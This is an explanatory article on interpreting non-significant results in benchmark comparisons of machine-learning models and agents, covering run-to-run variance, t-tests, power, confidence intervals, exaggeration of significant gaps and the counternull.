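# What a Non-Significant Result Does and Does Not Show in Machine-Learning Benchmark Comparisons

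## What is being tested when two models are compared on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, or methods of training them, by running both candidates on the same tasks and seeing which scores higher. Scores vary from run to run, so careful researchers add a statistical test, which calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one they found. The result is often "not statistically significant". What a reader can conclude from that depends on which claim the researchers were testing, and that claim is easy to misidentify.

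The most common score is the share of tasks a model gets right. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement on statistics for AI evaluation from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this score can be used to answer two different questions: how well the model does on these exact tasks, and how well it would do on the larger population of similar tasks. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the score is usually the reward the program collects. A *run* is one complete execution of the procedure under test. For a training method, that means training a model and then testing it. For a coding agent (a language model that writes and executes code with the help of tools), it means one pass through all the tasks.

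### Why the same method scores differently the second time

Training a neural network involves chance. The network's internal numbers start at random values (the initialisation), and the training program shuffles the examples into a random order. Both depend on the *seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured the effect of changing only the seed. They trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, with the same data, settings and number of training steps, and tested each version on the same questions. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 out of 100, a spread of 7.7 points. Before this, they had attributed smaller gaps to better data or a better training schedule.

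This spread between identically prepared runs is the *run-to-run variance*, and a single source of chance can produce most of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a small language model five times with a new initialisation and a new data order, five times with only a new initialisation, and five times with only a new data order. The standard deviation of the loss (roughly, how far a typical run's error in predicting text was from the average) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, but fixing one source clearly did not make the results steady. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also fixed the data order and changed only the initialisation, and the benchmark accuracy of its 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied substantially.

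Some benchmarks give noisier scores than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained a one-billion-parameter model ten times with new initialisations and ten times with new data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most across these runs were largely those whose scores also fluctuated within a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the highest and lowest accuracies among the last 30 saved versions of one model differed by 1.7 points.

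Chance enters again when the finished model is tested. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so it can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

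Evaluators can switch the random drawing off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token every time. Even this does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the same request to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. The post traces the differences to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Adding in a different order changes the rounding slightly. That can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model takes, and everything after that token may then change.

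Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how such rounding affects scores. They tested four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups that differed in type of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For the least stable model, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 across the set-ups was about 9 points with 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers.

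### The observed gap and the true difference

Because of all this, a method has no single score. It has a range of possible scores with some long-run average, and each run is one draw from that range. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial whose running example compares two algorithms on a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, write μ for the long-run average and x̄ for the average over the runs someone has actually made. For two methods A and B:

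observed gap = x̄_A − x̄_B

true difference = μ_A − μ_B

The *observed gap* is calculated from the recorded scores. The *true difference* is the difference between the average scores the two methods would get over infinitely many runs, and we can't observe it directly.

"A beats B" is a claim about the true difference, because people who use a comparison to choose a model or a training method care about the runs they have yet to make. If the claim concerned only the runs already made, subtracting the scores would settle it and no one would need a test. The observed difference can be far from the true one, as the three Greek models show. If the second and third were mistaken for rival methods, the reported gap would be 7.7 points, but the true difference is zero because the method was the same.

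The observed gap can also favor the weaker model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent with a language model 52 times each on one data-analysis task, enough to estimate which of any two pairings was weaker. When they compared only three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Small leads on a leaderboard are suspect for the same reason. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build web applications, two models scored 0.001 apart, while each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found spreads of 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs and point out that an apparent improvement from 31% to 33% may come from one lucky run of an unchanged agent.

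The question a comparison answers depends on what changes from run to run. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing predictors, which are finished models, from comparing learning algorithms. A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers of blood cells wants to know which one makes fewer errors on new cells. A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm wants to know whether it would produce better models if they were trained afresh on other data. Testing one trained model from each algorithm many times answers the hospital's question but not the researcher's.

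### From two sets of scores to a verdict

A statistical test starts with two hypotheses about the true difference. In this case, the *null hypothesis*, which the test tries to reject, is that the difference is zero. The *alternative hypothesis* is that it is not zero. Researchers who care only whether a new method is better can use a one-sided test, in which the null hypothesis is that the new method is no better than the old one. Researchers need not believe the null hypothesis. They use it because it leads to a definite prediction. If A and B perform equally well, observed gaps will scatter around zero, and the scatter between runs indicates how widely.

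In an invented example, models A and B are tested in three runs each. A scores 71, 74 and 77 percent, and B scores 68, 71 and 74 percent. Their averages are 74 and 71 percent, so the observed gap is 3 percentage points in A's favour.

The researchers first ask how precisely they have measured that gap. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For the average of n runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, so more runs make it smaller. Each model has three runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of each average is about 1.7 points. The standard error of the gap is larger, about 2.4 points, because both averages are uncertain. The observed gap of 3 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the measurement is imprecise.

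Next they calculate the *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis (that the true difference is zero) and the test's other assumptions hold. A common choice of test is the t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error and works out how often chance alone would give a ratio at least that large. For these scores the two-sided p-value is about 0.29, so if A and B were truly equal, about 29 in every 100 such experiments would favour one model or the other at least this strongly.

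The last step is to compare the p-value with the *significance level*, or alpha, a threshold that researchers fix in advance, most often at 0.05. They reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below this threshold. Here the p-value is 0.29, so they do not reject it, and the result is *non-significant*. If model A had scored 80, 83 and 86 against the same scores for B, the gap would have been 12 points and the p-value about 0.008, so they would have rejected the null hypothesis.

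A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equal, so 0.29 does not mean there is a 29 percent chance that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation, not only the null hypothesis. These include assumptions about how people collected the data and chose which results to present. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources available to it. The most generous set-up scored 6 points above the strictest, with a p-value below 0.01. If a lab had tested A on the generous set-up and B on the strict one, a small p-value could have reflected the computing resources rather than the models.

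### Two ways to be wrong

The true difference is either zero or not, and the researchers either reject the null hypothesis or do not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The true difference is zero | The true difference is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers reject the null hypothesis** | False alarm (type I error). Probability: alpha | Correct detection. Probability: the power of the test |
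| **Researchers do not reject it** | Correct non-rejection. Probability: 1 − alpha | Miss (type II error). Probability: 1 − power |

A *false alarm* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Suppose a lab enters the same model twice under two names and compares the entries. If the test's assumptions hold, about one such comparison in 20 will show a significant difference at a significance level of 0.05. The significance level is therefore also the rate of false alarms when the null hypothesis is true.

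A *miss* is the failure to reject a null hypothesis that is false. In the invented example, not rejecting the null hypothesis at p = 0.29 is a miss if A really is better than B, and correct if the two models are equal. The six scores are not enough to tell which is the case.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the true difference has a stated size. The size matters because a test that easily detects a 20-point difference may rarely detect a 2-point one. If A were truly 3 points better than B, and scores varied between runs as much as they do in the example, a comparison with three runs of each model would reach significance only about one time in six.

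### The range behind the verdict

A *confidence interval* gives more information than a verdict of "rejected" or "not rejected". It is the range of true differences that a test at the matching significance level (0.05 for a 95 percent interval) would not reject. In the invented comparison, the 95 percent interval runs from about −3.8 to +9.8 points, so the test would not reject any true difference between B being nearly 4 points better and A being nearly 10 points better.

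The 95 percent describes the procedure that produces the intervals. Greenland and colleagues explain that if researchers compute such intervals repeatedly, with every assumption correct, 95 percent of them will contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviews empirical studies and reports that, across them, a high proportion of respondents overstated how certain it was that the interval contained the true value.

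The interval also shows why statisticians write that they "fail to reject" the null hypothesis after a non-significant result, rather than that they "accept" it. The researchers assumed that the two models were equal and did not find enough evidence against that assumption. The interval from −3.8 to +9.8 contains zero, but it also contains leads for A of 2, 5 and 9 points, and a test of any of those values would also have ended in a failure to reject. If failing to reject a value meant accepting it, the researchers would have to accept all of these incompatible values at once.

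## Why can a large gap between average scores fail to be convincing?

A large gap between average scores can be as poorly supported as a 3-point gap from three runs if its standard error is also large. For example, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah. Such an algorithm has to try actions it would not otherwise take, so one variant adds random noise to the program's actions and the other adds it to the parameters, the internal numbers of the neural network. The researchers ran each variant five times with different seeds and scored each run by its average reward in the last 100 test episodes.

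| | Action noise | Parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 5 |
| Average reward | 3,523 | 4,905 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1,341 | 990 |

Parameter noise scored 1,382 points higher on average, a gap equal to 39 percent of the lower average. The p-value was 0.1, however, so at a significance level of 0.05 the test did not reject the null hypothesis that the variants perform equally well.

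### The test, step by step

The p-value comes from Welch's t-test. The ordinary t-test assumes that both methods vary equally from run to run, which Colas and colleagues note is rarely true of two different algorithms. Welch's version drops that assumption. It starts by dividing the observed gap by its standard error:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here x̄ is a method's average score, s is the standard deviation of its runs and N is the number of runs. For action noise, s² / N is 1,341² / 5, or about 359,656. For parameter noise, it is 990² / 5, or 196,020. These add up to 555,676, and the square root of that sum, about 745, is the standard error of the gap. Dividing the gap of 1,382 by 745 gives a t of about 1.85, so the gap is less than two standard errors.

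How surprising a ratio of 1.85 is depends on how well the runs pin down the spread, because the standard error is itself an estimate. The *degrees of freedom*, written ν, measure this:

ν ≈ (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / [ (s₁²/N₁)² / (N₁ − 1) + (s₂²/N₂)² / (N₂ − 1) ]

With five runs of each variant, ν is at most 8, when the two spreads are equal. It falls towards 4 as one variant accounts for nearly all the variation. For the Half-Cheetah figures, ν is about 7.4.

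The last step is to look up 1.85 in the t-distribution with 7.4 degrees of freedom, the bell-shaped curve that the ratio would follow over many repetitions if the variants were equal and the scores of each were normally distributed. About 10 percent of the area under the curve lies above 1.85 or below −1.85, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

The same curve gives the confidence interval. With 7.4 degrees of freedom, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis only if the gap exceeds about 2.34 standard errors, which here is about 1,746 points. The 95 percent interval is therefore 1,382 plus or minus 1,746, or from about −364 to 3,128. At the lower end, parameter noise would be slightly worse than action noise. At the upper end, it would earn nearly twice as much reward. Five runs of each variant left all of that range open. (The bootstrap, a resampling method that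 is unreliable with so few runs, did find a significant difference in the same data.)

### What the gap, the spread and the number of runs each contribute

The t statistic depends on three quantities. The first row below shows the comparison as measured. Each of the other rows recalculates t with one quantity changed and the other two held fixed, to show that quantity's effect.

| What changes | Gap | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | Two-sided p-value |
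|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,382 | 745 | 1.85 | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| A gap of 2,000 | 2,000 | 745 | 2.68 | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Half the standard deviation in both variants | 1,382 | 373 | 3.71 | 7.4 | 0.007 |
| Ten runs of each variant | 1,382 | 527 | 2.62 | 16.6 | 0.018 |
| Twenty runs of each variant | 1,382 | 373 | 3.71 | 35 | 0.0007 |

The t statistic is proportional to the gap and inversely proportional to the spread. It grows more slowly with the number of runs, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Going from five runs to twenty halves the standard error, as does halving the spread. The two rows with t = 3.71 still have very different p-values, because twenty runs give a much better estimate of the spread than five do.

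We can use these rows to calculate the smallest gap that would be significant at the 0.05 level. With the Half-Cheetah spreads, that gap is about 2,770 points for three runs of each variant, 1,750 for five, 1,110 for ten and 760 for twenty. The observed gap of 1,382 would therefore be non-significant with five runs and significant with ten, even though the averages are the same.

Conversely, a gap that is small next to the run-to-run variation can be very convincing if there are enough runs. In the experiments of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the finished predictor ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Moving the agents to a larger language model raised the average score by 0.0091, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of one agent with one model. But the experiments had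 150 usable runs with the smaller model and 144 with the larger, so the gain was 7.1 standard errors from zero. The Half-Cheetah gap is larger relative to the variation between runs, at about 1.2 standard deviations, but much less convincing because it is only 1.85 standard errors from zero.

A higher score on one run can even weaken the evidence for a difference. In the second version of the invented comparison, where A scored 80, 83 and 86 percent, the 12-point gap had a p-value of about 0.008. If A's best run had scored 98 instead of 86, the gap would grow to 16 points, but the standard deviation of A's runs would more than triple, from 3 points to about 9.6, and the p-value would rise to about 0.09. A's average would then depend heavily on one run that looks unlike the other two, and three runs are too few to tell how often such a run would come up again.

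### Why few runs leave the spread uncertain

The standard deviation of five runs is a rough estimate of the true standard deviation, the one that would emerge over many more runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value is about 800 to 3,850 for the variant with a measured standard deviation of 1,341, and about 590 to 2,850 for the variant with 990.

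Small samples also tend to underestimate the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues show that the estimate from five normally distributed runs is on average about 6 percent too low, and that an estimate 40 percent too low is not unusual. By calculation, about one experiment in six gives an estimate at least that low. An estimate that is too low makes the standard error too small and t too large, so a gap due to chance can look convincing.

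The t-distribution allows for uncertainty in the estimated spread by being wider than the normal curve when there are few degrees of freedom. If researchers knew the true spread exactly, a gap of 1.96 standard errors would be enough for significance at the 0.05 level, but with 7.4 degrees of freedom they need 2.34. Treating the Half-Cheetah spreads as exact would lower the p-value from about 0.10 to 0.064, which would overstate the evidence from five runs.

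The three runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-language models had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, almost all of it due to the one that scored 68.7. If they had trained only the other two, which scored 76.2 and 76.4, they would have estimated a standard deviation of about 0.1 and concluded that their recipe was extremely stable. They think occasional failure, with roughly one run in three ending up about 8 points low, is more likely than an even scatter around the average. The formulas above assume bell-shaped data, so they are only approximate for scores like these. The DDPG scores that Colas and colleagues collected also seemed to fall into two clusters.

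### The same comparison with ten runs

After the non-significant result, Colas and colleagues compared the variants again with ten runs of each, a number they chose with a power calculation. Action noise averaged 3,690 and parameter noise 5,323, with standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454. They report a p-value of 0.0037 and reject the null hypothesis.

Recomputing the test from these averages and standard deviations gives a different figure. The gap is 1,633 and the standard error is about 574, so t is about 2.85 with 16.7 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.011 for a two-sided test and 0.006 for a one-sided test. Rounding in the reported numbers is far too small to explain the discrepancy. The verdict is the same either way at a significance level of 0.05, but not at 0.01. The recomputed 95 percent interval runs from about 420 to 2,850, so it no longer includes zero.

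Parameter noise had the smaller standard deviation with five runs (990 against 1,341) and the larger one with ten (1,454 against 1,086). Total variation went up, but the result became significant because the gap grew by about 250 points, the additional runs lowered the standard error, and the required multiple of the standard error fell from 2.34 to 2.11. Even after ten runs of each, the interval is wide enough that parameter noise's advantage could be modest or very large.

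### Large gaps between identical systems

Chance can produce a large gap even when the true difference is zero. If the two Half-Cheetah variants were equal and the standard error were 745, the observed gap would still average about 600 points in one direction or the other, which is 17 percent of the lower average score.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on the same simulated runner, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves were far apart, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. The test covered the whole course of training, so its p-value is not directly comparable with one calculated from final scores. The figure also shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. Still,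 the example shows that two average curves can look clearly different even when each comes from five runs of the same method.

The same paper shows how much the noise depends on the algorithm. On Half-Cheetah, the 95 percent interval for DDPG's average reward ran from 3,664 to 6,574, while TRPO's ran from 999 to 1,464. Because DDPG's average is much less certain, a gap of 1,382 points is weaker evidence of a real difference between two variants of DDPG than between two variants of TRPO.

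Repeated runs of coding agents show similar variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the typical standard deviation between runs of one agent-model pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average. In an earlier, broader round, they ran six agents three times each on each of six model set-ups. On four of the set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the gap between the best and worst run of a single agent. They calculated that six equally good agents would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance. On the other two set-ups, the ratios were 1.9 and 3.0, mostly because one agent had used little of its computing budget.

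*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) presents a system that gives a coding agent feedback after it fails a task. The paper tests it on Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, by running the same agent and language model once with the feedback and once without. Because the feedback begins only after a failed first attempt, the paper also treats the first attempts in the two runs as a repeat measurement of one system, though the experiment was not designed for that. The temperature was zero in both runs, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) flipped between pass and fail, and 27 of the 50 projects had different first-attempt scores. On one project, the first-attempt pass rate went from 30 percent to zero. Many flips cancelled out, so the overall first-attempt rates were 18.0 and 16.4 percent. In a second pair of runs, with a different language model, 12.7 percent of tasks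 flipped.

This control is flawed because an agent that fails a task twice skips the rest of the project. Feedback that helps an agent solve an early task therefore gives it a first attempt at later tasks that it would otherwise have skipped, so the feedback could have affected some first-attempt scores. The projects where Yang and colleagues had switched the feedback off do not have this problem. In five of those, which combined the visible part of a website with its server, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 38 to 17 percent between the runs. Neither run had any feedback, so the whole 21-point gap was noise. The skipping rule probably made the gap larger, since one early failure can make an agent miss most of a project. Yang and colleagues conclude that gaps of up to 6 points in the overall score can arise from run-to-run variance alone.

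In an experiment with agents on four tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 46.1 percent of the variance in scores to differences between configurations and 53.9 percent to repeating the same configuration. Those figures cover only genuine attempts. In 42 percent of cases, the agent finished the task in some repeats of a configuration but not in others, and an average over completed runs would hide this additional variation.

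Comparing a single run of each system is even riskier, because one run gives no information about run-to-run variance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26 percent of the comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, about five times the nominal rate. Colas and colleagues also found a significant difference between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, so a t-test on several runs can still produce a false positive.

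### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

Wide run-to-run variance can also cause the gaps that pass the test to overstate the true difference. With a standard error of 745 and 7.4 degrees of freedom, only gaps above about 1,750 points are significant at the 0.05 level. If the true difference between the Half-Cheetah variants were 800, a five-run experiment with that standard error could produce a significant result only by overstating the difference at least twofold. Even if the true difference were the observed 1,382, any significant result would overstate it by at least 26 percent.

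Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of this overstatement the *exaggeration ratio*. It is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, over many repetitions of an experiment with the same design, divided by the true difference. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which they call a type S error. By their method, if the true difference in the Half-Cheetah comparison were 800, about one experiment in eight would give a significant result. The average significant gap would be about 2.8 times the true difference, and about 4 percent of the significant gaps would favour the worse variant.

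Their example comes from a survey in which 56 percent of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48 percent for other parents. The p-value was 0.015. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so a difference smaller than about 6.5 points could not have been significant. Yet earlier research on sex ratios had usually found differences of around 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time. The survey had 2,972 respondents, a large sample in most settings but far too small to reliably detect a difference of the likely size.

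Exaggeration shrinks quickly as power grows. Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 at 80 percent power and find that exaggeration becomes troublesome below about 50 percent. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies the same calculation to language-processing models. When researchers compare two classifiers by accuracy, exaggeration gets worse when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller, or the models agree on fewer of the examples.

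The twofold figure for Half-Cheetah assumes that the standard error stays at 745, but in a real repetition each set of runs would give its own estimate of the spread. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, point out that a small sample may by chance show very little spread, which allows a smaller gap to reach significance. The overstatement still remains severe on average. In their simulations, where the true difference was half a standard deviation, the average significant estimate was 2.1 times the true difference at 20 percent power, 1.4 times at 50 percent and 1.13 times at 80 percent. When power was below 30 percent, fewer than one in twenty significant estimates with the correct sign were within 25 percent of the true value.

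These calculations depend on an assumed true difference, which researchers have to take from outside the experiment because the observed gap may already be exaggerated. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly of "rhetorical value" and said he would not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them before and after data collection. That criticism concerns whether researchers should report an exaggeration ratio for their own study. The arithmetic still holds, because if only gaps above 1,750 can pass, any gap that passes will be larger than a true difference of 800.

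Choosing the highest scorer has a similar effect, even when nobody runs a significance test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, describes a procedure that compares several variants and sends only the leader to a confirmation test. If five variants are all as good as the baseline, the leader will still beat the baseline by 2.4 points on average. With two variants, the expected lead is 1.2 points.

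Public leaderboards pick winners from much larger fields. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 software tasks. They consider noise from the choice of tasks, which would be present even if each model always gave the same answer to a given task. They estimate that the tied leaders' score of 79.2 percent is about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their method on 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.73.

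## Does "not significant" mean "no difference"?

A non-significant result does not mean there is no difference between two models. Zero is only one of many values for the difference that fit the scores, as the interval for models A and B showed. Colas and colleagues add that noise may be hiding a real difference.

Anyone can repeat the Half-Cheetah test assuming a true gap other than zero, by subtracting the assumed value from the observed gap of 1,382 points. The standard error is still 745 points.

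| Assumed true difference | Distance from the observed gap, in standard errors | Two-sided p-value | Verdict at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 2.52 | 0.04 | Reject |
| 0 | 1.85 | 0.10 | Do not reject |
| 500 | 1.18 | 0.27 | Do not reject |
| 1,382 | 0 | 1.00 | Do not reject |
| 2,764 | 1.85 | 0.10 | Do not reject |
| 3,000 | 2.17 | 0.065 | Do not reject |
| 3,500 | 2.84 | 0.02 | Reject |

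A difference of zero fits the data, but so does a difference of 3,000 points, which is 85 percent of the average reward for action noise. The observed gap fits best. A researcher who reports "no difference" after this test has picked zero from a range about 3,500 points wide, without any reason in the scores to prefer it.

Scientists had noticed this problem by 1935, when Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a naturalist at an English fisheries laboratory, wrote to *Nature* about it. His letter, reprinted in Inman (1994), *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*, complained that many British researchers used one test both to refute a hypothesis and to confirm its opposite. For a large range of results, he wrote, neither can be assumed true, and "Judgment must be reserved." For example, if a sample just fails to differ significantly from a bell-shaped distribution, that does not make it likely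 that the sample came from one. Karl Pearson, who had devised the test in that example, replied that he had never taken a well-fitting curve to be the true one. He added that researchers need more than about 100 observations to tell a bell-shaped distribution from a flat one.

### The counternull

In the table, 2,764 has the same p-value as zero. A difference of 2,764 is therefore the *counternull*, the non-zero difference that the data support exactly as well as zero. Rosenthal and Rubin introduced the term in *The Counternull Value of an Effect Size* (1994). When the estimate scatters symmetrically around the true value, as the t-test assumes, the counternull is twice the observed gap.

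If the p-value of 0.10 is a reason to believe that the two variants perform equally well, it is an equally good reason to believe that parameter noise is better by 2,764 points. Rosenthal and Rubin proposed reporting the counternull next to the p-value to discourage readers from treating a failure to reject as an estimate of zero, and from taking a small p-value as proof that a finding is scientifically important.

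When a result is non-significant, a reader can double the reported gap to get a difference that the experiment failed to exclude, even if the paper reports no standard deviations or intervals. This doubled gap, the counternull, has the same p-value as zero, so it lies inside the confidence interval too. In the invented comparison of models A and B, where the gap was 3 percentage points, an advantage of 6 points for A fits the scores as well as no advantage does.

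The counternull can mislead when the observed gap is close to zero. If the Half-Cheetah variants had averaged 100 points apart, with the same standard error, the counternull would be only 200 points, but the 95 percent interval would still run from about −1,650 to 1,850.

### What Fisher, Neyman and Pearson meant

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the null hypothesis with a tea-tasting experiment in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a chapter reprinted from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and she has to sort them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to do this, so a person with no such ability would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting every cup correctly. Sorting them all correctly would therefore be significant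 at the 0.05 level.

Suppose she gets three of the four cups of each kind right. Guessing would do at least as well in 17 cases out of 70, or about 24 percent, so the result is non-significant. But she may have claimed only to be right more often than not, and with eight cups, one mistake of each kind is enough to make her fail. With twelve cups, six of each kind, the same mistakes would still give a significant result, because guessing does at least that well in only 37 cases out of 924, or about 4 percent. Her ability is the same in both experiments, but only the larger one can detect it when she makes these mistakes.

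Fisher concluded that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". His reason is that researchers can calculate what chance would produce only from an exact hypothesis. In his example of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first, "she cannot tell the difference" is exact, but "she can tell the difference" is not, because it does not specify how often she would be right. The claim that she is never wrong is also exact, and one mistake would disprove it, but no finite number of correct answers could prove it. In a benchmark comparison, "the true difference is zero" is exact, whereas "the true difference is not zero" covers a lead of 50 points as well as one of 3,000.

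In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They proposed treating tests as "rules to govern our behaviour". A researcher calculates some quantity from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a fixed limit, and otherwise accepts it. This doesn't tell the researcher whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. But over many cases, someone who follows the rule will reject true hypotheses no more often than, say, once in 100 times, and may also have evidence of rejecting false ones often enough.

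On this reading, "accepting" the null hypothesis is a decision to act. A lab that finds no significant difference between two training methods may adopt the cheaper one without having to believe that they perform equally well. It is following a policy whose long-run errors it has agreed to tolerate, and it can defend that policy only if it knows how often the policy would miss a difference that matters. Neyman and Pearson also wrote that when a result falls outside the rejection region, researchers may either accept the hypothesis or remain in doubt.

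Neyman (1957) later explained in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation* that "accept" was merely a shorter way to write "abstain from rejecting". He criticised a common practice in field trials that combine several treatments. Researchers tested whether the treatments influenced each other's effects, found nothing significant, and then averaged each treatment's effect as if there were no such influence. Neyman often found that the test had only about a one-half chance of detecting a seriously misleading influence, so failing to detect one did not mean very much. He called it "obviously precipitous" to act as if the null hypothesis had been established. He thought a decision in its favour was justified only if the test had a large chance, such as 0.95 or more, of detecting an error big enough to matter.

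In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) collect similar remarks from Neyman's other papers. Neyman called it "a little rash" to trust a hypothesis because a test had failed to reject it, and preferred the wording "no evidence against H is found". He also accused Fisher of much too automatically treating a large p-value as confirmation of the null hypothesis, and if he was right, Fisher did not always follow his own rule.

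Fisher and Neyman disagreed about whether a failure to reject can ever count in favour of the null hypothesis. Fisher held that a false acceptance has no meaning in a simple test of significance, because the only predictions available come from the null hypothesis. The post *R.A. Fisher* (2017) reprints the summaries of a later exchange in which they still disagreed. In 1955 Fisher listed errors of the "second kind" (misses) among the phrases that had misled mathematicians. Neyman replied in 1956 that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternatives to the null hypothesis and the probabilities of both kinds of error. Neither position lets a researcher conclude from a p-value of 0.10 that the two Half-Cheetah variants perform equally well.

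### When a non-significant result is evidence for equality

Neyman's condition makes sense because failing to find a difference is informative if the test would probably have detected one. To calculate the probability that there is no difference, we have to assume how plausible that was before the experiment, and Neyman and Pearson designed their tests to avoid such assumptions.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 comparisons between two methods, the true difference is zero in half and the same nonzero size in the other half. At a significance level of 0.05, about 950 of the 1,000 comparisons between equal methods will be non-significant. If the power to detect the difference is 0.2, about 800 of the 1,000 comparisons between unequal methods will also be non-significant. Equal methods therefore account for 950 of the 1,750 non-significant results, or 54 percent. They made up 50 percent of all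 the comparisons, so a non-significant result here is very little evidence that two methods are equal.

In general, if π₀ is the probability of no difference before the experiment:

P(no difference, given a non-significant result) = π₀(1 − α) / [π₀(1 − α) + (1 − π₀)(1 − power)]

| Power to detect the stated difference | Probability of no difference, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
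| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

With a significance threshold of 0.05, a test with a power of 0.05 is equally likely to give a non-significant result whether or not the difference exists, so such a result doesn't change the odds that it does. If the power is 0.95, a non-significant result turns even odds into odds of 19 to 1 in favor of no difference.

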